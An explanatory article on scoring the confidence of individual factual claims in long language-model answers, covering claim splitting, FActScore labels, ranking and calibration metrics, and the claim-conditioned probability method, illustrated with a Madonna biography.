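# Estimating Confidence in Individual Claims Within Long Language Model Answers

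## What a claim-level confidence score is and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that answers questions using patterns it learned from very large amounts of text. Its answers often contain mistakes that read just like the correct parts. A claim-level confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for one statement in such an answer. A higher number means the statement is more likely to be true. Each statement is an atomic claim, a short sentence that carries one piece of information and can be judged true or false. Many papers report uncertainty instead, where a higher number means more doubt, and reversing the scale converts one to the other.

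Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, print a model's reply to a request for a short biography of the singer Madonna. It has five sentences, and one reasonable way of splitting them gives seventeen atomic claims:

| Sentence | Atomic claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | Madonna is American. She is a singer. She is a songwriter. She is an actress. She is a businesswoman. |
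| 2 | Her birth date is August 16, 1958. Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. She is best known for her provocative image. She is best known for her music. |
| 3 | She has sold over 300 million records. She is one of the best-selling music artists of all time. |
| 4 | She has won numerous awards. She has won 20 Grammy Awards. She has won a Golden Globe Award. She has won an Emmy Award. |
| 5 | She does philanthropic work. She is an activist on social issues. |

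Fifteen of these hold up, if one is relaxed about "best known for". Madonna has won seven Grammys, not 20, and lists of her awards show no Emmy. (She has two Golden Globes, so "a Golden Globe" passes.)

An ideal score for the whole answer, equal to the share of true claims, would be 15/17, or 0.88. A reader would learn that the biography is mostly right but would have no reason to trust the birthplace more than the Grammy count. A stricter rule, under which one error makes the answer false, would discard fifteen true claims to remove two false ones. Scoring each sentence does not solve the problem either, because the awards sentence is half right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language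 Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a few whole-answer scores track a biography's overall accuracy almost as well as averaged claim scores do. However, a whole-answer score cannot show which claims are wrong.

### Tokens, samples, hidden states and entailment models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. After "She has won numerous awards, including", the model might give "20" a probability of 0.35, "seven" 0.20 and "several" 0.10, with the rest spread over many other tokens (these figures are invented). If the software picks "20", its token probability is 0.35. That probability is low partly because "seven"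 is a competing answer about the number of awards, and partly because the sentence could continue in other ways, such as with "several". A low token probability therefore does not by itself mean that the model is uncertain about a fact.

The software can always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same prompt can give a different text each time, and each text is called a sampled answer. If ten sampled biographies of Madonna all give Bay City as her birthplace but disagree about her Grammys, that is evidence that the claims about her Grammys are less reliable.

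To produce the probabilities, the model passes each token of the text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state (or activation). These numbers have no readable labels, but a small classifier can learn to predict from them whether a claim is false.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a separate program, much smaller than the language model. It takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, "Madonna has won seven Grammy Awards in total" contradicts "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards", implies "Madonna has won a Grammy Award", and is neutral towards "Madonna comes from Michigan". The order of the texts matters because having won a Grammy does not imply having won seven. Fadeeva and colleagues tried entailment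 models with between 22 million and 350 million parameters, and the smallest did as well as the largest.

Confidence methods use entailment models to decide whether two differently worded texts agree. An entailment model estimates the probabilities that one text implies, is neutral toward, or contradicts the other, and methods can combine these into a single score in several ways. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score could be the entailment probability, 0.6, or the probability of no contradiction, 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. It could also leave out the neutral probability, which gives 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. The choice matters when a sampled answer does not mention a claim, because the omission lowers the entailment probability but leaves the probability of no contradiction high.

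### Splitting, scoring and using the scores

Nearly all the methods share a pipeline, which Bouchard and colleagues describe in three steps. The method first splits the answer into claims (decomposition). It then scores each claim using evidence such as token probabilities or sampled answers. Finally, it uses the scores, most simply by flagging every claim that scores below a chosen threshold.

A language model usually does the decomposition, and it need not be the one that wrote the answer. How finely it divides the answer affects every later score. Methods based on token probabilities also need to match each claim to words in the original answer, because the probabilities belong to those words and not to the rewritten claims. Fadeeva and colleagues had a language model list the words in the original sentence from which each claim derives. For one model, Vicuna 13b, they found no match for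 about 5% of the claims and left those out of the experiment.

Applications use the claim scores in different ways. Fadeeva and colleagues highlight doubtful passages for the reader, but leave a word unmarked if it also belongs to a claim that scored well. In the Madonna answer, "won" belongs to every claim in the awards sentence, so only the words specific to a doubtful claim would be highlighted. Other systems delete the low-scoring claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest, or average the claim scores into one number for the whole answer.

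The methods differ in how much access to the model they need. White-box methods need its token probabilities or hidden states. Black-box methods need only text, so they resample answers or ask the model how sure it is. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 methods. Three of them read internal states, so they could run on Llama-3-8B, whose weights are public, but not on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

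In practice, services differ in how much access they give to a model. Some commercial services return token probabilities but no hidden states. OpenAI's interface gave Fadeeva and colleagues at most five alternative tokens per position, where their method normally used ten, and they suspect that this hurt their results on GPT-3.5-turbo. The service through which Bouchard and colleagues ran Llama 4 returned no probabilities at all. The P(True) method needs little beyond the model's text. It prompts the model to say whether a claim is true and uses the probability of a single token, the "True" at the start of the reply.

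### Where the true and false labels come from

Testing a confidence score requires claims already known to be true or false. Most work on long answers gets them from FActScore, a procedure Min and colleagues designed to grade models. It labels each claim in an answer by whether a chosen reference source supports it. An answer's grade is the fraction of its claims that are supported (0.88 for the Madonna answer), and a model's grade is the average over the prompts it answered. Research on confidence uses the labels for individual claims.

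Min and colleagues first did this by hand. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the atomic claims in each biography, and other annotators marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Biographies had 26 to 41 claims each, and annotating one cost about four dollars. When two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

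The automatic version, which later studies mostly use, has these steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A search component retrieves passages from Wikipedia that bear on the claim.
3. A second prompt puts the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" to a language model.
4. The claim counts as supported if "True" gets the higher probability or, where the service hides probabilities, if the reply contains the word.

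For the Grammy claim, the search should find a passage that gives the count as seven, and the judging model should output "False". Min and colleagues report that their best automatic estimates come within two percentage points of the human grade. That comparison uses the overall percentage for a model, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, and some labels on individual claims are still wrong.

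"Supported" is narrower than "true". In one biography of the actor Kang Ji-hwan, the annotators rejected the claim that he had given money to charities because his Wikipedia page mentions no donations, though he may well have made some. The definition also assumes that support is never debatable, that all claims weigh the same, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the procedure, keeps all three assumptions. Biographies fit them fairly well, which is one reason so much of the evidence in this field is about biographies. Subjective claims such as "best known for her provocative image" do not fit, and Bouchard and colleagues had a model filter them out before computing any claim-level results.

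The share of supported claims varies a good deal between test sets. Fadeeva and colleagues asked for biographies of 100 very famous people, and Wikipedia supported 71% of the claims by Mistral 7b and 89% of those by GPT-3.5-turbo. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of prompts. On 500 biography prompts, 65% to 79% of the claims were supported. On 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, 68% to 74% were.

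### Measuring ranking

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, if three true claims have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false claims have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83. The best claim-level AUROC that Bouchard and colleagues obtained on biographies was 0.80, which means about one pair in five was in the wrong order.

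When a study pools claims from many answers, most pairs match a true claim about one person with a false claim about another. Min and colleagues found that the supported share of ChatGPT's claims fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. A score that only distinguished famous people from obscure ones would therefore get a respectable AUROC on such a pool, but it would not help judge the Grammy count.

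PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores find errors when false claims are the target. It is computed by flagging claims one at a time, from the lowest score upwards. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims flagged so far. In the example, the claim at 0.3 comes first and is false, so precision is 1 and recall is one half. The next claim, at 0.6, is true and lowers precision to one half. The claim at 0.7 is false, which brings recall to 1 and precision to two thirds. Averaging the precision at the two false claims gives 0.83, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence.

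The chance level also differs. For PR-AUC it equals the share of false claims, here 0.4, so raw values from different test sets are not comparable. Fadeeva and colleagues' method gets a PR-AUC of 0.34 on Mistral 7b and 0.14 on GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of this gap comes from the difference in the share of false claims, which is 0.29 in the first set and 0.11 in the second. Bakman and colleagues prefer the prediction rejection ratio, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. It measures how accurate the remaining answers are as one discards the least certain ones, scaled so that random discarding scores 0 and ideal discarding scores 1.

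### Measuring calibration

All of these measures depend only on how the scores rank the claims. A score is calibrated if its values can also be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the claims scored around 0.8 are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting the claims into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and taking the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight given to bins that hold more claims. The best possible value is zero, and the result depends somewhat on the width of the bins.

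The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between each claim's confidence score and its outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. For the five claims above, it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09)/5, or about 0.16. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the Brier score, so a high value alone does not show which is the cause.

Good ranking and good calibration can come apart completely. Take four claims, two of them true and two false, and three ways of scoring them:

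| Scoring | True claims | False claims | AUROC | ECE (bins of 0.1) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Rescaled | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The overconfident scores rank every true claim above every false one, but they imply that about 96% of the claims are true when only half are. Their Brier score is worse than that of the constant score, which is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one claim from another. Rescaling corrects the overconfidence without changing the ranking, but it requires some labelled claims.

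A real score can also rank claims better than other scores do and still be poorly calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues tested scores on ten combinations of model and question set. On one of them, PageRank, which is computed on a network linking claims to the sampled answers that contain them, ranked claims best, with an AUROC of 0.67. Its calibration error was above 0.6 on all ten. A reader could still use PageRank to choose the most doubtful tenth of an answer to check, but not to hide every claim with less than a 90% chance of being true, because a PageRank value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

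## How splitting an answer into claims changes the scores

AUROC, PR-AUC and calibration error are all computed from a fixed list of claims, but a different model or prompt would produce a different list from the same answer. A full pipeline extracts the claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops opinions and trivia, removes duplicates and, if the method uses token probabilities, matches each claim to the words it came from. Mistakes at any of these steps can change the confidence scores, the true and false labels used to test them, or both.

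### Extracting the claims

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) shows how claim extraction can go wrong, using the made-up sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." An extractor that returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" has low coverage and leaves the sentence's false statements unchecked. An extractor that adds "Charles Babbage was a dancer" has low coherence, because the sentence says nothing about dancing. The extractor made this error, but it counts against the model that wrote the sentence. The claim "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" has low atomicity because it combines two statements, one false and one true, which then share a single score.

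"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" compared six ways of splitting on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. Its measure, DecompScore, is the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support, as judged by a language model. Scores ranged from 20.0 for the coarsest method to 42.3 for the paper's own. The FActScore prompt scored about 32, although it used the same example sentences as the paper's prompt and almost the same instruction. The main difference was how the example sentences were split. For the paper's prompt, they were split by hand until each claim gave a property of one thing or a relation between two, an idea taken from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of sentence meaning. What counts as an "atomic" claim therefore depends heavily on a few examples in the prompt.

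A high count does not prove that a split is good. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) used the same prompt on a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson. The output included both "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" and "He gained recognition for his role in Schindler's List in the mid-1990s". The longer claim implies the shorter one, but DecompScore counts both. A different prompt in the same paper produced "The time period of the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995", which is not about Neeson. When the sentence had Neeson's name in place of "He", the first prompt added a claim that his recognition came after the film's release, which the sentence does not state. Across whole biographies, the original sentences supported about 96% of the claims from this prompt, so at 43 claims per biography, roughly two were claims the answer never made.

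Such claims make confidence harder to estimate. A token-based method cannot match them to words in the answer. A method based on resampling may give them a low score because few other answers repeat them, but that score does not measure the model's knowledge. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined whether splitting helps fact-checking at all and, according to Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, found a trade-off between accuracy and noise.

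### Putting the context back

Claims from the middle of a paragraph often begin with "He" or "The album". Decontextualization replaces such words with names and adds whatever else a reader would need to understand the claim on its own, but it can add too little or too much.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". If "She" is replaced only with "Ann Jansson", evidence about a different Ann Jansson can make the claim look supported. A model rating its own confidence in that version could also confuse the two people. The rewrite needs to say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF would be too much detail, since many documents about the right person leave those facts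 out.

They turn this into two criteria for a rewritten claim, and call a claim that meets both a molecular fact. First, the rewrite should mean, on its own, what the original claim meant in its context. Second, among all the rewrites *m* that meet the first criterion, it should have the largest *E(m)*, the set of documents that fully support *m*.

The second criterion also matters for confidence scores that compare claims with sampled answers instead of documents. Suppose nine of ten sampled answers say that an album came out in 2018, and four of those nine also call it a compilation. A score based on entailment would be about 0.9 for "The album was released in 2018" and about 0.4 for "The compilation album was released in 2018". The second score is lower because the sampled answers must also support the word "compilation", even though the model's confidence in the year is the same.

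To see how often added context causes a claim to be rejected, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, extracted the atomic facts and rewrote them with two prompts. One was a plain request for context. The other came from a fact-checking system called SAFE and was stricter about additions. An entailment model picked out the rewrites that implied at least two atomic facts. For each of these, a language model wrote an artificial article that supported all the facts in the answer except one of the added ones. If a checking model accepted the original claim based on this article but rejected the rewrite, the addition had caused the rejection.

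This happened to 13.4% of claims with the plain prompt and 3.9% with the SAFE prompt. Gunjal and Durrett then read the cases themselves and found that some additions were necessary, such as "In the US" before "all taxes must be paid by April 15". Excluding these, they judged that 9.6% of claims had harmful additions with the plain prompt and 1.7% with the SAFE prompt. For biographies with 30 claims each, that would be about three claims per biography with the plain prompt and one claim in every two biographies with the SAFE prompt.

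Their other experiment tested whether claims had too little context. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and rested on the right person's page. To make the molecular version of a claim, GPT-4 Turbo first named the claim's subject and decided from memory whether other people had that name. It then added a distinguishing detail, such as a profession, if needed.

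| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Plain prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but even the molecular version led to wrong verdicts on more than 60% of the unsupported claims. One reason to prefer it to the plain prompt is that it adds less unnecessary detail. In a hand check of 25 claims, 13 molecular rewrites were both clear and free of such detail, compared with 4 from the plain prompt and 6 from SAFE. The sample was small, though, and the molecular claims were still almost twice as long as the originals.

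The order of splitting and rewriting also matters. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze tried several arrangements on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. They labelled the claims in two ways. The usual FActScore check gives the judge a single version of each claim. The other check, which they call DnDScore, gives the judge the short claim with its context, and the judge verifies only the short claim. The table gives the average share of claims that the judge marked as supported. In the second and fourth rows, the FActScore column refers to the rewritten claims.

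| Arrangement | Claims per biography | FActScore | DnDScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewrite | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewrite, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one prompt | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The supported share ranges from 33% to almost 62%, even though the biographies are the same. For the claims in the last row, rewriting alone switched about 16% of the FActScore labels from false to true and about 3% from true to false. In nearly half of the switches to true, the rewriting had replaced a pronoun with a name. For example, the judge labeled "She has appeared in several television series" false and "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series" true. The judge was a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might handle "She" better, since the FActScore prompt names the subject of the biography.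 But any such switch can change the measured AUROC even when the confidence scores stay the same.

Rewriting a claim can also introduce errors. "He began his wrestling career", about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, became "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, began his wrestling career". The added name belongs to another wrestler, and the judge rejected the whole claim. In another case, the judge accepted a claim that Prince Daniel, "who is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip", belongs to the Swedish royal family, although the two men are brothers-in-law.

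DnDScore guards against both problems by keeping the context separate from the claim being checked, and it accepted the short claim about Fuerza Guerrera. Compared with judging the short claims alone, it switched 16.5% of labels to true and only 0.5% to false. Some of these changes are clearly corrections, but others may occur because a judge becomes more lenient when it sees more supporting text. The experiment has no human labels, so it is hard to tell whether DnDScore's labels are better overall.

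### Dropping opinions, trivia and duplicates

Some claims are not worth scoring, such as the two "best known for" claims in the Madonna answer, which are matters of opinion. Dropping them changes the share of true claims only from 15/17 to 13/15. Claims such as "She is one of the best-selling music artists of all time" are harder to filter. This one sounds like praise, but sales figures can settle it, so a filter should keep it.

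Obvious and repeated claims inflate an average. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They report that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80% without conveying anything of substance. An average of confidence scores has the same weakness, because a model is likely to be very sure of such claims.

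Their remedy, Core, selects a subset of the claims before checking any of them. Each claim has a weight, and Core looks for the subset with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another and at least a fixed share of the claims follow from the text they came from. An entailment model tests both conditions.

The weight can be the same for every claim, or it can measure how informative each claim is. To measure this, one first lists statements that are true of nearly any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists". The weight is then −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the claim given those statements. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets about 3.0, so obvious claims add almost nothing.

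This weighting partly works against keeping claims atomic. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so Core can keep only one of them, and the longer claim has the larger weight. If a claim splits into two parts, Core keeps the whole claim whenever its probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. This suits grading the whole answer, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know which detail is doubtful, because the remaining claim may contain several details.

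Removing duplicates changes the scores of ordinary biographies less than the Biden example suggests. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze applied Core to claims produced by splitting alone, the number of claims per biography fell from 43.5 to 24.0, but the supported share fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The duplicates were apparently about as accurate as the other claims. The share fell more, from 44.6% to 40.9%, when sentences were rewritten before splitting. Rewriting had repeatedly inserted the same background information, and splitting turned each insertion into a claim. Core still kept several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" because their wording differed slightly.

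### Matching claims to tokens

Fadeeva and colleagues could not match 5% of the Vicuna 13b claims to words in the answer, because ChatGPT, which did the matching, either declined to reply or listed words that the answer did not contain. Leaving those claims out may bias a test slightly, since the claims that an extractor has reworded most are presumably the most likely to go unmatched.

A matcher can also match a claim to the wrong words in the answer. The Madonna answer mentions a Golden Globe Award and an Emmy Award, and a matcher that picks the wrong "Award" gives one claim a probability that belongs to the other. Decontextualization makes such errors more likely. In "Madonna has won an Emmy Award", the name replaces "She" from the answer. The matcher can leave the name out, or it can match it to "Madonna" in the opening sentence, where the model was copying the prompt and was almost certain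 of the word. If the rewritten claim says "the American singer Madonna", its score may also include the probabilities of "American" and "singer".

### One sentence cut in different ways

The awards sentence from the Madonna answer shows how these choices affect the scores. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.35 to "20", 0.95 to "Grammy", 0.60 to "Golden Globe" and 0.30 to "Emmy" (all invented), and ignore the other words. The simplest confidence score for a claim is the product of its word probabilities. A common alternative, the geometric mean, corrects for length by taking the *n*th root of that product, where *n* is the number of words in the claim.

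| Cut | Claim | True? | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | She has won 20 Grammys, a Golden Globe and an Emmy. | No | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Three claims | She has won 20 Grammys. | No | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| | She has won a Golden Globe. | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | She has won an Emmy. | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Extra claim | She has won a Grammy. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the product rejects the single long claim, including its true statement about the Golden Globe. When the claim is split into three, the product rejects the two false claims and keeps the true one. The geometric mean does worse here because it keeps the false claim about the Grammy count, which scores 0.58. The high probability of the word "Grammy" offsets the low probability of "20".

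Adding the last claim raises the average product from 0.41 to 0.55 and the share of true claims from one third to one half. Both rise because the extractor restated an easy part of a claim already on the list, not because the answer improved.

The product also gives longer claims lower scores, even when they contain no errors. Madonna's date and place of birth take five content words, if "Bay City" counts as one. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a single claim covering both scores 0.59, while separate claims score 0.73 for the date and 0.81 for the place. Both separate claims would pass a threshold of 0.7, but the combined claim would fail.

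### Are smaller units easier to rank?

Like the example, the results of Bouchard and colleagues suggest that splitting answers into smaller units helps. They split the same answers into sentences and into claims and scored both, mainly by comparing them with sampled answers. The best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.72 for sentences. On each of their ten combinations of model and question set, the best AUROC for claims was 0.05 to 0.12 higher than the best for sentences. However, methods that turn each sentence or claim into a question for the model usually did better on sentences, because very small claims make poor questions.

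Part of the advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. A sentence counts as true only if everything in it is true, so 35% to 58% of the sentences were true, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. That difference does not change AUROC by itself, but a false sentence may contain three true statements and one error, which makes it look much like a true one. A true sentence with many details can also score low because few sampled answers repeat them all. The study dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence, so the test was somewhat cleaner for claims.

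Wrong labels may also explain some of the gap. In a set with equal numbers of true and false items, if a share *r* of the labels is wrong at random, a score with a real AUROC of *A* will have a measured AUROC of about *A* − *r*(2*A* − 1). With 10% of labels wrong, 0.80 becomes 0.74. If the claim labels were perfect and 13% of the sentence labels were wrong, a real AUROC of 0.80 at both levels would be measured as 0.80 for claims and about 0.72 for sentences. Errors on that scale are possible, since Fadeeva and colleagues found that automatic FActScore labels matched human labels on only 77% of 100 claims, and the judge has more to check in a sentence than in a claim.

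The formula for label errors comes from Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, who built a benchmark, SALT, that avoids the problem. Each question has exactly one correct long answer, and a program knows it in advance. The main results cover six tasks:

- multiplying matrices;
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another;
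- predicting what a Python function returns;
- working out which variables in a set of logical formulas must be true or false;
- writing the complement of a DNA sequence;
- listing, in order, every word of some category in a passage.

Commas, spaces and line breaks divide the answer into atomic units, such as a single matrix entry, and into lines, such as a row of the matrix. A unit is correct if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the correct answer. Neither the splitting nor the labelling uses a language model. The study tested more than 50 models and got their confidence scores from token probabilities or by asking the model directly. It did not test resampling.

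Here the larger units were easier to rank, with higher AUROC across models for lines than for atomic units. In a paired test, the probability of so consistent a difference arising by chance was below one in a hundred million. Amit and colleagues also computed AUROC by comparing only units from the same answer. For atomic units, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, so some did no better than guessing. Calibration was about the same for both sizes.

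SALT uses very different units from Bouchard and colleagues, which may explain the apparent contradiction between their results. SALT's atomic unit can be a single number in a matrix, made up of only a few tokens. An atomic claim such as "Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan" is a full statement, so an entailment model can check whether ten other answers support it. In the Madonna example, the closest equivalent to a SALT unit is the "20" in "20 Grammy Awards", which is smaller than any claim.

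Labelling by position also puts small units at a disadvantage. Suppose the correct list is "cat, dog, fox, owl" and the model writes "cat, fox, owl". Only "cat" is in the right place, so "fox" and "owl" count as errors, although the model found both in the passage and may have been confident about them. When Amit and colleagues aligned the model's answers with the correct ones before comparing them, measured accuracy rose, most of all on the logic task. They still prefer strict positions because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is a mistake. The gap between lines and atomic units was small for DNA and much larger for listing words, and they do not claim to have fully explained it.

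Length could also be part of the explanation. In SALT, the score that ranked both lines and atomic units best was the sum of the log probabilities, which is the logarithm of the product in the table above. A longer line has a lower sum and more places for an error, so line length alone could help separate correct lines from incorrect ones when a test pools answers of different sizes. Length would help less with single matrix entries, which vary much less in length.

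So both results can be right. For ordinary prose and scores based on resampling, the evidence favours scoring claims over sentences. SALT gives a reason to be cautious about raw token probabilities when a claim depends on a single number or name, such as the Grammy count. Neither study scored the same units with both kinds of method, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the size of the unit and how much from the scoring method.

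## Confidence from token probabilities

A language model computes token probabilities as it writes, so a confidence score based on them needs no extra answers or outside sources. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes these scores as the usual baselines. But as the Grammy example showed, a low probability for "20" doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the number. Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to measure only that kind of uncertainty.

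### Three simple scores

Suppose a claim matches *n* words in the answer. The model gave these words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Three scores serve as baselines:

- The product is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Many papers call it maximum probability.
- Perplexity is exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*). It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a lower value means more confidence.
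- Maximum entropy takes the entropy at each of the claim's positions and keeps the largest. The entropy at a position is −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* runs over the probabilities of all the words that could have come next. Again, lower means more confidence.

Perplexity ranks claims in the same order as the geometric mean, so a high-probability word can still offset a low-probability one. Maximum entropy avoids this by using only the position where the model is most uncertain. In preliminary experiments, Fadeeva and colleagues found that maximum entropy worked noticeably better than the average or the minimum, which makes sense because one wrong word can make a claim false.

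Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. Suppose the model gives the word it writes a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If fifty alternatives have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. The product is the same in both cases, while the higher entropy in the second indicates much more doubt. But neither score depends on what the alternatives mean, and the fifty might all be harmless ways to continue the sentence, while the single one might be a different year of birth.

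### Why a low probability can be harmless

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of doubt that can lower a word's probability.

The model may split probability among several claims it could make next. After stating that someone went to university, it could give the year of graduation or the field of study. After "She was born", it could write "on" and give the date, or "in" and give the place. Changing the order of the claims or leaving one out does not make the text less accurate.

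The model's uncertainty may also be about how to word a claim. In a biography, the model could write that someone studied "art" or "painting", and if both words describe the same degree, they differ only in style.

Finally, the uncertainty may be about the content. If "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" are all likely as the field of study, there is a fair chance that the one the model writes is wrong. Only this third kind of uncertainty is useful for finding false claims. The simple scores mix all three kinds, so they give low confidence to many true claims that the model could have phrased differently or stated later.

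### From the definition to a ratio

CCP is the probability of a word's meaning, given that the model is making this type of claim at this point:

CCP(*x*) = P(meaning of *x* | earlier text, claim type of *x*)

For the "20" in the Madonna answer, the condition is roughly "the model is about to say how many awards she has won". By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(meaning of *x* and claim type of *x* | earlier text) / P(claim type of *x* | earlier text)

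Fadeeva and colleagues then assume that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. If the meaning is "she won 20", the claim type is already fixed, so the numerator is simply the probability of the meaning. Several words can carry the same meaning, such as "20" and "twenty", and their probabilities add up. The probability of the claim type is a larger sum, which covers every word that would state a number of awards, whatever the number. This gives

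CCP(*x*) = (total probability of words with the same meaning as *x*) / (total probability of words that make the same type of claim as *x*)

The ratio excludes uncertainty about wording by adding up the probabilities of synonyms in the numerator, and uncertainty about what to say next by leaving other types of claim out of the denominator.

### Computing CCP

No program can look up a word's "meaning" or "claim type" directly, so CCP uses an entailment model to sort the alternatives:

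1. Give every function word in the claim, such as "the" or "in", a score of 1.
2. For each other word, take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote. A search procedure called beam search completes any that the model has only begun.
3. Put each alternative after the words that precede it in the same claim, and use the entailment model to compare this fragment with the one that ends in the original word.
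4. If the new fragment implies the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as the same type of claim with different content. If it is neutral, discard it.
5. Divide the total probability of the entailing alternatives by the total for the entailing and contradicting ones.
6. Multiply the results for all the words in the claim.

The entailment model only assigns the labels. The probabilities in the ratio come from the language model. Here are two words from the Madonna answer, with invented numbers:

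| Word | Its own probability | Entailing | Contradicting | Neutral | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20" (awards) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| "philanthropic" (work) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

For "20", the entailing words are "20" (0.35) and "twenty" (0.05), the contradicting words are "seven" (0.20) and "five" (0.10), and words such as "several" are neutral. The ratio is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 0.57. For "philanthropic", the model could have written "charitable" (0.25) or moved on to something else, but it gave almost no probability to contradicting words. "20" and "philanthropic" have nearly the same probability, yet CCP clearly separates the false claim from the true one. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test on this answer, CCP highlighted the number of awards, while the product highlighted a correct claim.

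A single wrong label can greatly reduce a claim's confidence. If the entailment model labeled "charitable" as contradicting "philanthropic", the second ratio would fall to 0.40/0.66, or 0.61, and the confidence of the whole claim would fall too.

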